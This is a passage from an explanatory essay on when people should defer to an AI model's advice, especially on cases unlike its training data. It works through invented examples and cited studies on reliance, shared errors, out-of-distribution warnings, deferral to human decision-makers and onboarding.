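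P(model right | they disagree) = a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c].

This is more than a half exactly when a is greater than c, so the person should follow the model if it is more accurate than they are. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes always following the AI in such a situation as a simple way for a person to improve.

| Invented figures | Model's accuracy (a) | Person's accuracy (c) | Chance the model is right when they disagree |
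|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar case | 85% | 80% | 59% |
| Unfamiliar case, person much worse | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| Unfamiliar case, person slightly worse | 75% | 78% | 46% |

In the second row, the model has become ten points less accurate, but the person should defer to it more than before because their own accuracy has dropped further. In the third row, the person should keep their own answer.

Between the first two rows, the model's odds of being right, a/(1 − a), fall from 5.7 to 3, and the person's fall from 4 to 1.5. Dividing the model's odds by the person's gives the odds that the model is right when they disagree, which rise from 1.4 to 2. The case for deferring gets stronger whenever the person's odds shrink by a larger factor than the model's. Comparing percentage points can mislead, because a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% more than halves the odds, while a drop from 60% to 55%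 cuts them by less than a fifth.

Strictly applied, the rule is to follow the model every time in both of the first two rows. Deferring more often makes sense only if people can tell which cases they are good at. Suppose a person knows that they are right on 95% of one half of the familiar cases and 65% of the other half, which averages 80%. They should keep their own answer in the first half and take the model's in the second. Most disagreements arise in the second half, so the ideal switch fraction is 68%. Now suppose they are right on 70% of one half of the unfamiliar cases and 50% of the other. The model's 75% accuracy is higher than theirs in both halves, so the ideal switch fraction is 100%. Switching more would therefore be correct, although an experimenter who saw it rise from 68% to 100% as the model got worse might call it overreliance.

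### What the published accuracies imply

The accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for people and models working alone suggest instead that people had less reason, on average, to defer on the unfamiliar cases. In ICPSR, the formula gives the model a 58% chance of being right in a disagreement about an older defendant and 49% about a younger one, so deferring on the younger defendants would have been about as accurate as choosing at random. In COMPAS, the chance falls from 56% to 52%.

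These figures are too imprecise to show whether the true values are above or below 50%. The test pool had only 180 cases of each kind, so chance could easily move the model's measured accuracy by three or four points, and the gaps between people and models on young defendants were under two points.

The biographies need a different formula, because with five professions to choose from, a person and a model can disagree and both be wrong. If wrong answers fall evenly on the four other professions, two wrong answers differ three times out of four, so the denominator gains a third term, ¾(1 − a)(1 − c). On long biographies the model is then right in 68% of disagreements, the person in 22% and neither in the rest. On short ones the figures are 53% and 35%. The model no longer has to be right more than half the time to deserve deference, only more often than the person. It still was, but its advantage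 had shrunk from about 3 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. (The professions were ones that a classifier often confused, so the wrong answers probably weren't spread evenly.)

House prices are different again, since a person can settle on a figure between their own estimate and the model's. If neither tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are independent, the best weight of advice is

h² / (h² + m²),

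where h and m are the typical (root-mean-square) errors of the person and the model. Say the person is typically off by $40,000 on familiar houses and the model by $20,000. The ideal weight is 0.80. On unfamiliar houses, let the model's error double to $40,000. If the person's grows to $90,000, the ideal weight rises slightly, to 0.84. If it grows only to $50,000, the weight should drop to 0.61.

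### When people and models make the same mistakes

People and models often use the same cues, so their errors are rarely independent. For a yes-or-no question there is a version of the rule that doesn't need independence. Let D be the share of cases on which the two disagree. The two kinds of disagreement add up to D, and the difference between them is a − c, so

P(model right | they disagree) = ½ + (a − c) / 2D.

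Shared mistakes make D smaller. This moves the probability further from a half but never across it, so it is still better to follow the more accurate side. In ICPSR, for instance, if mistakes were independent, the model would be right in 58% of its disagreements with unaided people about older defendants, but it was right in about two-thirds of them. For younger defendants it was right in roughly half, much as expected under independence.

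Shared mistakes reduce the value of having two opinions. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated how closely the judgements of people and image classifiers were correlated on 4,800 pictures with varying amounts of noise. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, and about 0.7 between two people. In their model, two equally good judges with correlation ρ are as informative as 2/(1 + ρ) independent ones. A person and a classifier would then count as 1.4 independent opinions, and two people as 1.2.

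Trouble starts when people count the shared part twice. Suppose a judge and a model both notice that a defendant once missed a court date, which by itself would put the chance of a violation at 73%. The judge also knows something reassuring that the model doesn't, and so arrives at 38%. The model, with only the missed date to go on, says 73%. It has told the judge nothing new, and the answer should stay at 38%. A judge who treats the model as an independent witness will add its evidence to their own and end up at 62%, on the wrong side of the line. (On the log-odds scale, the missed date counts +1 and the reassuring fact −1.5; the mistake is to add the +1 again.)

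Radiologists did something close to this in the study that produced the weights of 0.26 and 0.87 given earlier. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet it didn't improve their diagnoses on average, because it helped when they were uncertain but made their diagnoses worse when they were confident. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its findings as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving advice too little weight cannot by itself make decisions worse than having no advice, but ignoring the overlap can.

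In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model when AI advice does more harm than good. In their model, the value of advice is the new information it brings minus a penalty for misusing it. If the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, even a weak AI helps. At moderate overlap, a strong AI improves people's decisions but a weak one makes them worse. At high overlap, people who double-count the shared information never do best with the AI's help, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. They argue that overlap depends much more on the subject than on how capable the AI is. If that also holds under covariate shift, a model that gets weaker on unfamiliar cases could go from helping people to harming them, even if they treat its advice the same way.

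When a person and a model make the same mistake, the person can also become too sure of the wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams could get advice from AI systems. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a mistake, but they missed 64.5% when one AI supported their wrong answer.

### Following at the right rate and in the right cases

Counting every wrong answer a person accepts as overreliance, as Raees and Papangelis do, penalises people even when deferring was the better bet. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Hullman and two others, avoids this by defining reliance as a rate:

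reliance = P(final answer is the AI's | the AI's answer differs from the person's own).

The switch fraction measures how often a person follows the AI. The appropriate level is the rate at which an ideal decision-maker would follow it, knowing how likely the person and the AI each are to be right given everything visible in the case. Overreliance is a higher rate than that, and underreliance is a lower one.

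A person can follow the AI's advice at the right rate but in the wrong cases, so the framework splits the shortfall in two. *Reliance loss* comes from following the advice too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from failing to tell when the AI is the better choice and when it isn't. To separate the two, the researchers work out how well the ideal decision-maker would do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

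Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 cases. The model is right in 80% of the 60 cases with older defendants and 25% of the 40 cases with younger ones. Always following the model gives 58 right answers, and always ignoring it gives 42.

| Invented figures | Follows model, older | Follows model, younger | Reliance | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
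| Ideal judge | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge who ignores age | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 51.6 | 0 | 26.4 |
| Judge who follows too often | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80% | 68 | 10 | 0 |

The judge who ignores age relies on the model at exactly the appropriate rate and does worse than one who overrelies. (The framework divides both losses by 20, the gap between the ideal judge and the better of the two fixed policies, so that experiments can be compared.)

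The team reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, on questions from the entrance test for US law schools, the original researchers had suspected that the problem was people following the AI too often. People did so, but this caused little of the loss in their performance, most of which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on predicting rearrest, asking people for their own answer first brought their reliance closer to the right level but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The main calculations let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same outcomes it was scored on, which can exaggerate discrimination loss, though the team reports that a coarser method supported its conclusions.

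In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed interfaces made people follow correct advice more often but did not make them better at telling correct advice from wrong.

The framework doesn't separate two possible sources of discrimination loss: misjudging the AI's chance of being right and misjudging one's own. People can make both mistakes on an unfamiliar case. Relying on the less accurate of the two lowers expected accuracy by the difference between a and c. For example, someone who is right 78% of the time but feels only 60% sure will wrongly defer to a model that is right 75% of the time, and lose three percentage points. If they are instead right 60% of the time but feel 78% sure, they will wrongly ignore the same model and lose fifteen points.

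### When nobody knows how accurate the model is

When inputs differ from the training data, the model's accuracy on them is usually unknown. One response is to average over the possibilities. If the model is equally likely to have stayed at 85% accuracy or dropped to 45%, a person who follows it will be right 65% of the time on average, so someone who is right 60% of the time alone should still defer. A more cautious person might want a guarantee of doing no worse than they would alone, which the possible drop to 45% rules out.

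Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a guarantee is possible for numerical estimates. Scale the truth so that its variance is 1. Let R be the share of that variance which the person's own estimate explains, δ the smallest covariance with the truth that the model could plausibly have, and γ the largest covariance between the person's errors and the model's. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) The person can be sure of gaining from the model only if

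γ < δ(1 − R).

Suppose δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. For a person who explains 80% of the variance, the right-hand side is 0.1, which is below γ, so they should ignore the model. For a person who explains 40%, it is 0.3, so they can safely give the model some weight. Even a very cautious person therefore has more reason to use a model of uncertain quality when they know little themselves. But the shift also affects δ, the least that the model might achieve. If δ falls to 0.3, the right-hand side for the second person drops to 0.18, and giving the model weight is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

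The problem would remain even with good confidence scores. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that even if a person and a model are both perfectly calibrated, any fixed rule for combining their stated probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two. The only exception is a rule that practically always sides with the same one. The following example of 150 cases, with invented figures, shows how this can happen.

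| Person's probability of "yes" | Model's probability of "yes" | Cases | Cases where the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| 40% | 70% | 50 | 20 |

The person and the model are both calibrated. When the person says 70%, for instance, the answer is "yes" in 70 cases out of 100. Each alone is right in 100 of the 150 cases. Always choosing the more confident answer means always answering "yes", which is right in only 90. Someone who knew the whole table would answer "no" in every disagreement and be right in 110. The person needs to know how often each is right when they disagree, and nobody has that table for a new kind of case.

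The theorem leaves one exception. A calibrated judge who is completely certain is never wrong, so it is always safe to let one side decide and the other override it when completely certain, but not when only 95% sure. Peng and colleagues suggest using people this way to catch a model's obvious errors.

A formula for combining human and model judgements that is learned on familiar topics may work poorly on a new one. Byun and Wilder tested this with forecasts by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They fitted a formula on all topics but one, then compared it on the omitted topic with a formula fitted on that topic. The first formula's mean squared error was six times as large for survey experiments about immigration attitudes and nearly seven times as large for those about race and ethnicity. On some other topics, it did just as well or better.

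How people's forecasts moved with the models' also varied by topic. This measure compares the forecasts, not their errors, and it didn't reliably predict where the borrowed formula would fail on the survey experiments, of which there were only 43 across ten topics. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) looked directly at who was right. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for groups of three people and 65.3% for an AI. But people corrected relatively many of the AI's errors on questions about deceptive AI systems, while on questions about bias and fairness, more often the AI was right and the people were wrong.

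### Unequal costs and looking further

So far we have treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that a judge considers detaining someone who would have kept the terms of release three times as bad as releasing someone who breaks them. The judge should then detain a defendant only if the chance of a violation is above 75%. Take the second case in the first table, where the model is right 75% of the time and the judge 60%, and assume that violators and non-violators are equally common and equally easy to judge. If the model predicts a violation and the judge doesn't, the chance of a violation is 67%, so the model is probably right but the judge should still release the defendant. If both predict a violation, the chance is 82%, which is high enough for detention.

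A high threshold for treatment can also make advice more valuable than it looks. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough by itself to justify treatment. If 1% of patients have the disease and each source independently multiplies the odds by 20, either source alone raises the probability to 17%, but both together raise it to 80%.

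Often, a judge can also ask for more information before choosing between two answers. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of extra information as the improvement in the expected result when an ideal decision-maker has it. In the paper's example, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 100 and carrying one needlessly is a loss of 50, so taking an umbrella is better if the chance of rain is above a third.

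If the chance of rain is 40%, taking the umbrella means an average loss of 30. A check that is right 90% of the time would cut the average loss to 7, so it is worth up to 23. If the chance is 5%, the same check is worth nothing, because even a prediction of rain would raise the chance to only 32%, which is too low to justify taking the umbrella. More information helps only if it could change the decision, and it tends to help most when the decision is close. By the ICPSR figures, a disagreement about a young defendant is about as close as a decision can be. A judge in that position would gain almost nothing from a better rule for choosing sides, but might gain a lot from calling the defendant's lawyer.

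### Is greater deference reasonable or a mistake?

Deferring more on unfamiliar cases can be justified even when people don't know how far the model's accuracy has dropped. Someone who is guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so following any model that is right more often will improve their accuracy. Even a model that fell from 85% to 55% would still be worth following. People also tend to defer too little when they find a task hard, as Liang and colleagues found in a study using moving dots. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), working with an AI helped most on the harder questions, and none of the 667 users was clearly worse off for having it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. However, that AI's accuracy was set at 75% by design, so its users were not dealing with a model that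 had become less accurate.

The objection is that feeling unsure is evidence only about c, while the rule compares c with a, and whatever makes a case hard for a person may make it hard for the model too. In all three of Liu and colleagues' datasets, the model's odds of being right fell by a larger factor than people's did, so anyone who deferred more because a case felt difficult would have overlooked the model's larger decline. After a shift, the model may even do worse than chance. For example, a linear model that learns from people over 25 that risk falls with age will predict the highest risk for 18-year-olds. If risk actually peaked at 25, the model would be wrong about many of them, and a person who was guessing would do worse by following it.

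Always deferring to the model also loses the correct answers that only people would give. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on most of its datasets, far more questions were answered correctly only by the AI than only by people. A shift in the inputs can add to the few that only people get right, as when a network misclassifies a photograph turned on its side that a person still recognizes.

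Deferring more is therefore defensible for someone who is close to guessing and has some reason to believe that the model isn't. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, laypeople judging young defendants were close to guessing, with 56% accuracy on the ICPSR data, but so was the model.

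## Which warnings, training and interfaces help?

A short message telling people whether a case is typical of a model's training data can help them decide how much to correct its prediction. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested such messages in online experiments where people could adjust an AI's predictions. They wanted to counter naive adjustment, their term for making similar corrections on typical and atypical cases when atypical cases should get larger ones.

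### Correcting a model by the same amount everywhere

Suppose a model's estimates are $10,000 too low for typical houses and $50,000 too low for atypical ones. People who price only one kind of house know roughly how much to add, but people who price an equal mix of the two settle on an amount in between.

| Invented figures | Added to typical houses | Added to atypical houses | Average distance from the ideal correction |
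|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal correction | $10,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| People who see only one kind | $18,000 | $42,000 | $8,000 |
| People who see both kinds | $30,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| The same people, if they trust the model less | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Adding $30,000 to the estimate for every house is too much for typical houses and too little for atypical ones. Trusting the model less on every house doesn't help, because larger errors on typical houses cancel the improvement on atypical ones. People can reduce their average error only by treating the two kinds of house differently.

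In the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of typical and atypical cases made predictions 143% to 176% further from the optimum than people who saw only one kind. (The increase in the example, from $8,000 to $20,000, is 150%.) Since people did much better with either kind alone, they evidently had some idea of the right correction for each but failed to switch between the two.

Naive adjustment differs from the effect that Chiang and Yin reported because it can occur even when people don't rely on a model more in unfamiliar cases. People who correct the model equally in all cases rely on it too much where it is weak and too little where it is strong. The ICPSR results look similar, since the model's advice seemed to influence people's judgments of younger defendants about as much as their judgments of older ones.

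In the second experiment, warnings marked cases whose features made them outliers, and endorsements marked cases with typical features. Warnings cut the distance between people's predictions and the optimal prediction by 35% on average, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. People who correct every case equally also need to know when to leave the model's prediction alone, which may be why endorsements helped nearly as much as warnings. If the same 49% reduction applied to the people in the first experiment, they would still be 24% to 41% further from the optimal prediction than those who saw only one kind of case.

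The third experiment added "fringeliers", DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' term for cases just outside the range of the training data. A 24-year-old defendant would be one for the court's model. The model is probably about as accurate for that defendant as for a 25-year-old, so a warning might lead people to overcorrect. The warnings and endorsements still worked when these cases were included.

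Someone has to know the training range to issue these messages. For the court's model, a single check on age would easily pick out the 20-year-old. Unusual combinations of values are harder to notice when each value is within the range. A 26-year-old with 30 earlier convictions may be unlike anyone in the training data, even if the data include plenty of 26-year-olds and a few people with 30 convictions.

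### Low confidence on unknown inputs

A model can also warn users by reporting low confidence, but ordinary classifiers often fail to do this on unfamiliar inputs. A model that can answer only "cat" or "dog" has to give one of those answers for a squirrel, and may do so with high confidence. Engineers have therefore built models that report low confidence on inputs outside the categories in their training data.

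Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, tested how people respond to such reports. They showed 130 people grids of 15 animal pictures, each with a model's label, and gave them 18 seconds per grid to correct the mistakes. The model mislabeled five pictures in every grid and marked exactly those five with a yellow border, which meant its confidence was below 80%. The other ten had green borders. The mislabeled pictures showed cats and dogs for half of the participants and, for the other half, other small mammals, such as squirrels, which the researchers had said the model could not classify.

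People corrected an average of 4.57 of the five mistakes when these involved cats and dogs, leaving 9% uncorrected, compared with 4.25 when they involved other animals, leaving 15% uncorrected. The group with other animals spent about half a second less on each correction and felt they better understood how the model worked. Both groups were about equally willing to rely on it in future.

People did slightly worse on the unfamiliar inputs, even with a warning that made obvious sense to them. Harris and colleagues suggest that these people may have become complacent because the model had flagged every unknown animal, or may have given up some accuracy for speed. They also note that the difference was small and could be due to chance.

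All participants saw the coloured borders, so the experiment doesn't show how much the borders helped. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which people made faster and better decisions with a model that flagged its uncertain answers than with one that was confident throughout. The flags in the 2025 experiment were also perfect, and no real model's flags would be. Participants could have checked only the pictures with yellow borders, but many checked the green ones too, and one complained that having to do so "defeats the purpose of the algorithm".

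### Passing unusual cases to a person

A system can let a person make some decisions instead of warning people about the model's predictions. For example, a detector can measure how much a new case differs from the training data, such as by computing its distance from the nearest training example. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a person decides the case, and otherwise the model does.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar. The model is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. The person is right on 80% of familiar cases and 75% of unfamiliar ones.

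| 1,000 cases (invented figures) | Unfamiliar cases caught | False alarms | Cases for the person | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, model decides everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 870 |
| High threshold | 50 | 18 | 68 | 875.7 |
| Low threshold | 90 | 180 | 270 | 865.5 |
| Perfect detector | 100 | 0 | 100 | 885 |

Each unfamiliar case the detector catches adds 0.15 right answers on average, and each false alarm loses 0.10, because the model is better than the person on familiar cases. The low threshold catches nearly all of the unfamiliar cases but raises so many false alarms that the system does worse than the model alone. The best threshold also depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. If only 10 in 1,000 cases were unfamiliar, even the high threshold would lower accuracy slightly, since it would catch five of them and raise about 20 false alarms.

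Developers can estimate the false-alarm rate in advance. If they set the threshold so that 5% of held-out familiar cases exceed it, about 5% of later familiar cases will too. They can't estimate the miss rate this way, because it depends on unfamiliar cases they don't yet have.

If the detector only triggers warnings and people still see the model's advice, a miss may do additional harm, because people who get warnings on some cases may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the model is reliable. An endorsement on a missed case would be worse, since it would give them an explicit reason to trust the model when they shouldn't.

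Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, explain why a system may need a separate detector for cases unlike the training data. Their system has a router, a second model that learns from past decisions whether the person or the AI will do better on a given case. Under covariate shift, neither the router nor the AI has examples of the new kind of case to learn from. The detector therefore checks each case first and sends it to the router only if it resembles the training data.

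Gao and colleagues build the detector using methods that draw a boundary around the training data. In one, the designer limits the share of training cases that may fall outside the boundary. After the system has been used on a small amount of new data, they suggest moving the boundary to wherever the overall results are best. The original boundary could be too tight, because the AI may still do better than people on cases just outside its training range.

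Sending unusual cases to people makes sense only if people are better at them. To support this approach, Gao and colleagues cite a study in which four-year-olds recognised unfamiliar images better than a leading algorithm did. However, later tests on distorted pictures showed that the best networks can beat adults. The approach would not clearly have helped in any of Liu and colleagues' three tasks either, because laypeople working alone did at best about as well as the model on out-of-distribution cases.

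A person's time also costs money. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, which involved no shift, the system assigned each of about 300 passages from biomedical journals to crowdworkers or an AI for labeling. A right answer earned one point, and asking a person subtracted a fixed fraction of a point. When that deduction was 0.1, the combined system scored 240, against 231 for the AI alone and 220 for people alone. When it was 0.5, the system assigned every passage to the AI.

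The router and the detector don't have to run one after the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes estimating how much of the uncertainty about a case comes from a lack of relevant data, then using that estimate to choose between rules for passing cases on. Two versions of this approach did better than existing methods in tests on fraud detection.

A warning reduces a detector's score to two categories. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recommend simplifying AI signals in general by showing people a few categories instead of the full signal, with boundaries chosen to offset people's biases. By this logic, the right threshold for a warning depends on how people react to it as well as on how good the detector is. If people override almost every prediction that carries a warning, the system should save warnings for very unusual cases.

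### Should the person see the model's answer?

When a system passes a case to a person, it can also show what the model would have answered. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether it should, using pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Movement, heat and wind can all trigger the cameras, and about seven in ten pictures show no animal. A model scores each picture from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pictures more likely to contain an animal.

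The system passes a picture to a person if its score lies between two thresholds:

θ₁ ≤ score ≤ θ₂.

To choose the thresholds, Bondi and colleagues tried many pairs and kept the one that made the person and the model most accurate together while deferring no more than about 1% of pictures to the person. Out of some 150,000 test pictures, the system deferred 1,297. The model was right on only 57.7% of those but 97.8% of the rest. The researchers estimate that people would need at most three hours to check a month's deferred pictures, compared with 302 hours to check all the month's pictures.

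This rule selects pictures the model is unsure about, and these may not be the ones unlike its training data. It would miss pictures that a model gets wrong with high confidence, as the digit-reading networks did with photographs of house numbers.

In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 deferred pictures. Some pictures came with a notice that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, some with both and some with neither. The researchers selected the pictures so that the model was right on exactly half.

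| What people saw with the picture | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4 |
| Notice that the model had deferred | 61.9 |
| The model's prediction | about 57 |
| Both | about 59 |

The notice alone worked best. Bondi and colleagues think it may have led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people spent. If they are right, the notice improved people's own judgement without giving them any advice.

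Seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy overall. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. People moved towards the model about equally readily in both cases. Seeing the predictions removed 15% of their disagreements with right predictions and 17% of their disagreements with wrong ones. The drop in accuracy was larger than the gain because, without seeing the predictions, people disagreed with about half of the wrong ones and about a third of the right ones.

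The harm would probably be smaller in practice, because the model was right on nearly 58% of the pictures it actually deferred. With that mix of right and wrong predictions, the same changes would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point instead of nearly two. Hiding the prediction would be a mistake if the model were much better than people on the deferred cases.

People moved towards the model's answer more when they were unsure of their own. Seeing the prediction raised agreement by 11.6 points when people had low confidence in their judgement and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. This supports the idea that self-doubt increases reliance. It also suggests that showing a weak model's answer is risky in deferred cases, which tend to be hard for people too.

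Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every dataset. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures also took the test. The notice improved both specialists' scores, but their other results differed somewhat from the laypeople's.

### Showing more of how the model decides

Another approach is to show people more about how the model reached its answer, so that they can spot its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tests this with a model that evaluates used cars from photographs and written specifications. 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or assessed used cars decided whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Car dealers and professional appraisers could not take part.

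Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some people also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. Some got a written explanation for each verdict they saw. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they conflicted.

| What people saw | Followed right advice (%) | Followed wrong advice (%) | Difference (points) | Right decisions (%) |
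|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8 | 56.2 | 11.6 | 61.8 |
| Separate verdicts added | 72.1 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 63.1 |
| Explanation added | 71.9 | 60.0 | 11.9 | 63.9 |
| Both added | 77.4 | 64.6 | 12.8 | 66.9 |

People's ability to tell good advice from bad hardly changed, as measured roughly by how much more often they followed right advice than wrong advice. With both additions, the share of right decisions rose by 5.1 points, but mainly because people followed the AI more often, whether its advice was right or wrong, and it was usually right.

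Such a gain depends on the AI's accuracy. If a shift in the inputs left the AI right only half the time, and people still followed right and wrong advice at the rates in the table, the fullest display would improve their decisions by just 0.6 points. Below about 47% accuracy, it would make their decisions worse. An experiment that used only familiar cases would make the display look useful but wouldn't show how much of its benefit would remain after a shift.

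The separate verdicts influenced people only when the two verdicts agreed. When they did, people who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). But the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign that it was right. Both verdicts came from the same model, GPT-5.1, and could easily share a mistake. For a car unlike any in the training data, two matching verdicts might reassure people even though the model has little basis for either.

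When the separate verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference. People rejected wrong advice 46.7% of the time if they saw the conflict and 46.2% if they didn't. Nobody had told them what a conflict meant, and in this experiment the advice was no more likely to be wrong when the verdicts conflicted. The results on wrong advice rest on only eight cars with matching verdicts and eight with conflicting ones, so a few unusual cars could have affected them.

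The researchers distinguish information about how a system reasons from information about whether its answer is right. A verdict based on photographs shows people what the AI concluded from them, but gives people nothing they could use to check the price. The same applies to interactive explanations, which did not help anyone in Liu and colleagues' experiment catch more errors. A warning that a case lies outside the training data is more relevant to whether the answer is right, because it gives people a reason to trust the model less on that case than on others.

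By this standard, the warnings and endorsements in DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' experiments improved discrimination, at least between typical and atypical cases. They led people to correct the two kinds of case differently, which a general rise or fall in trust would not have done. The warnings and endorsements weren't designed to show which predictions about atypical cases were wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement can't unduly reassure people. It also suggests explaining why they conflict and what this implies about the AI's reliability. These ideas are untested, and they would help only with systems whose conflicts predict errors.

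### Teaching people where a model fails

Training before people use a model can cover machine learning in general, like the literacy lessons that Chiang and Yin studied, or the faults of one particular model.

He and colleagues had people look for a model's faults themselves. Their 234 participants judged ten hotel reviews with the model's advice, did exercises on eight more, and then judged another ten. In the exercises, most participants saw the model's advice and coloured highlights on the words that had influenced it. They corrected any highlights that seemed wrong, decided whether the advice was right, and then found out what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback.

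Average accuracy fell from 67% to 63% among people who did this "debugging", which the researchers had hoped would teach them when to trust the model.

| When people at first disagreed with the model (%) | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to its advice when the advice was right | 38 | 30 |
| Switched to its advice when the advice was wrong | 36 | 39 |

Even before the training, people were about as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice. After the training, they accepted right advice less often but were no less likely to accept wrong advice. The figures for wrong advice are imprecise because the model gave it on only two reviews in each set of ten, but they show no sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

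The choice of exercises may be partly to blame. The model was wrong on four of the eight exercises, but on only two of every ten ordinary reviews. Someone who took the exercises as a fair sample would have thought the model much less accurate than it was. People already underestimated it, guessing that it had been right on about six reviews out of ten rather than eight.

The order of the exercises may have mattered too. After training, the group that started with the model's worst performances switched to correct advice 29% of the time, down from 43%. He and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression makes people underrate a model. In the group that started with the best performances, fourteen people later scored above 80% without following the model every time, compared with nine in the group that started with the worst. But the control group had eleven such people, and changes in reliance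 did not differ significantly between any of the four groups, so some of the decline may not have come from the training.

As the two literacy lessons showed, training that lowers trust everywhere can lose more right answers on familiar cases than it gains on unfamiliar ones. Telling people where a model fails is more targeted. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes giving people "behavior descriptions", details of how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. A judge using the court's model might read that it is right on 68% of defendants aged 25 or over but only 55% of younger ones. This gives the judge a reason to rely on the model less for younger defendants, which a single accuracy figure would not.

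The description would be more useful if it also included the judge's own accuracy on each group, since whether to follow the model depends on both the model's accuracy and the judge's.

People may remember a lesson better if they have worked through examples. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, proposes having people solve a set of selected cases and then helping them generalise to others, so that they form an accurate idea of the model's strengths and weaknesses. For example, judges might work through several cases in which the model did well on older defendants and badly on younger ones, and then learn that age was the common factor.

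Learned onboarding automates this process. An algorithm compares people's past decisions with the model's and searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the model too much or too little. It then describes each group in words and teaches people a rule for it, such as ignoring the model when the defendant is under 25. These rules are meant to help people discriminate between cases in which they should follow the model and cases in which they should not.

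Covariate shift leaves both descriptions and onboarding without the data they need. Reporting the model's accuracy on young defendants, or finding that people rely on it too much for them, requires outcomes from young defendants' cases, and none exist when the first 20-year-old comes to court. A developer who knows only the age range of the training data can warn the judge that the data included no one this young, but can't say how large a correction to make.

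## Do these findings carry over to language models?

Nobody yet knows whether people rely on a language model more when a request is unlike its training data. A language model is a machine-learning model that learns to continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT use one to write their answers. In several experiments, people accepted a language model's wrong answers. But no published experiment appears to have varied how far requests are from the training data and measured how much people rely on the answers, as Chiang and Yin did with a simpler model.

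### Too hard for the model, or unlike its training data?

Liu and colleagues knew which defendants were out of distribution because they had chosen the training data. A chatbot's training data cover much of the public web, and few companies publish what the data contain. When someone asks a chatbot about an obscure tax rule, neither that person nor a researcher studying them can easily find out how many similar texts the model learned from.

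The model's mistakes don't settle the matter, because a task can be too hard for a model without being unlike its training data. These illustrative examples keep the two apart:

| | Model usually succeeds | Model often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | Giving the date of a famous battle | Counting the letters in a common word (early chatbots) |
| Unlike the training data | Putting a list of invented names in alphabetical order | Translating into a newly invented language from a few examples |

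Researchers can write questions that a model can't have seen, but a new question isn't necessarily out of distribution. A 40-year-old defendant whose record was not in the training data is new to the court's model but is still in distribution.

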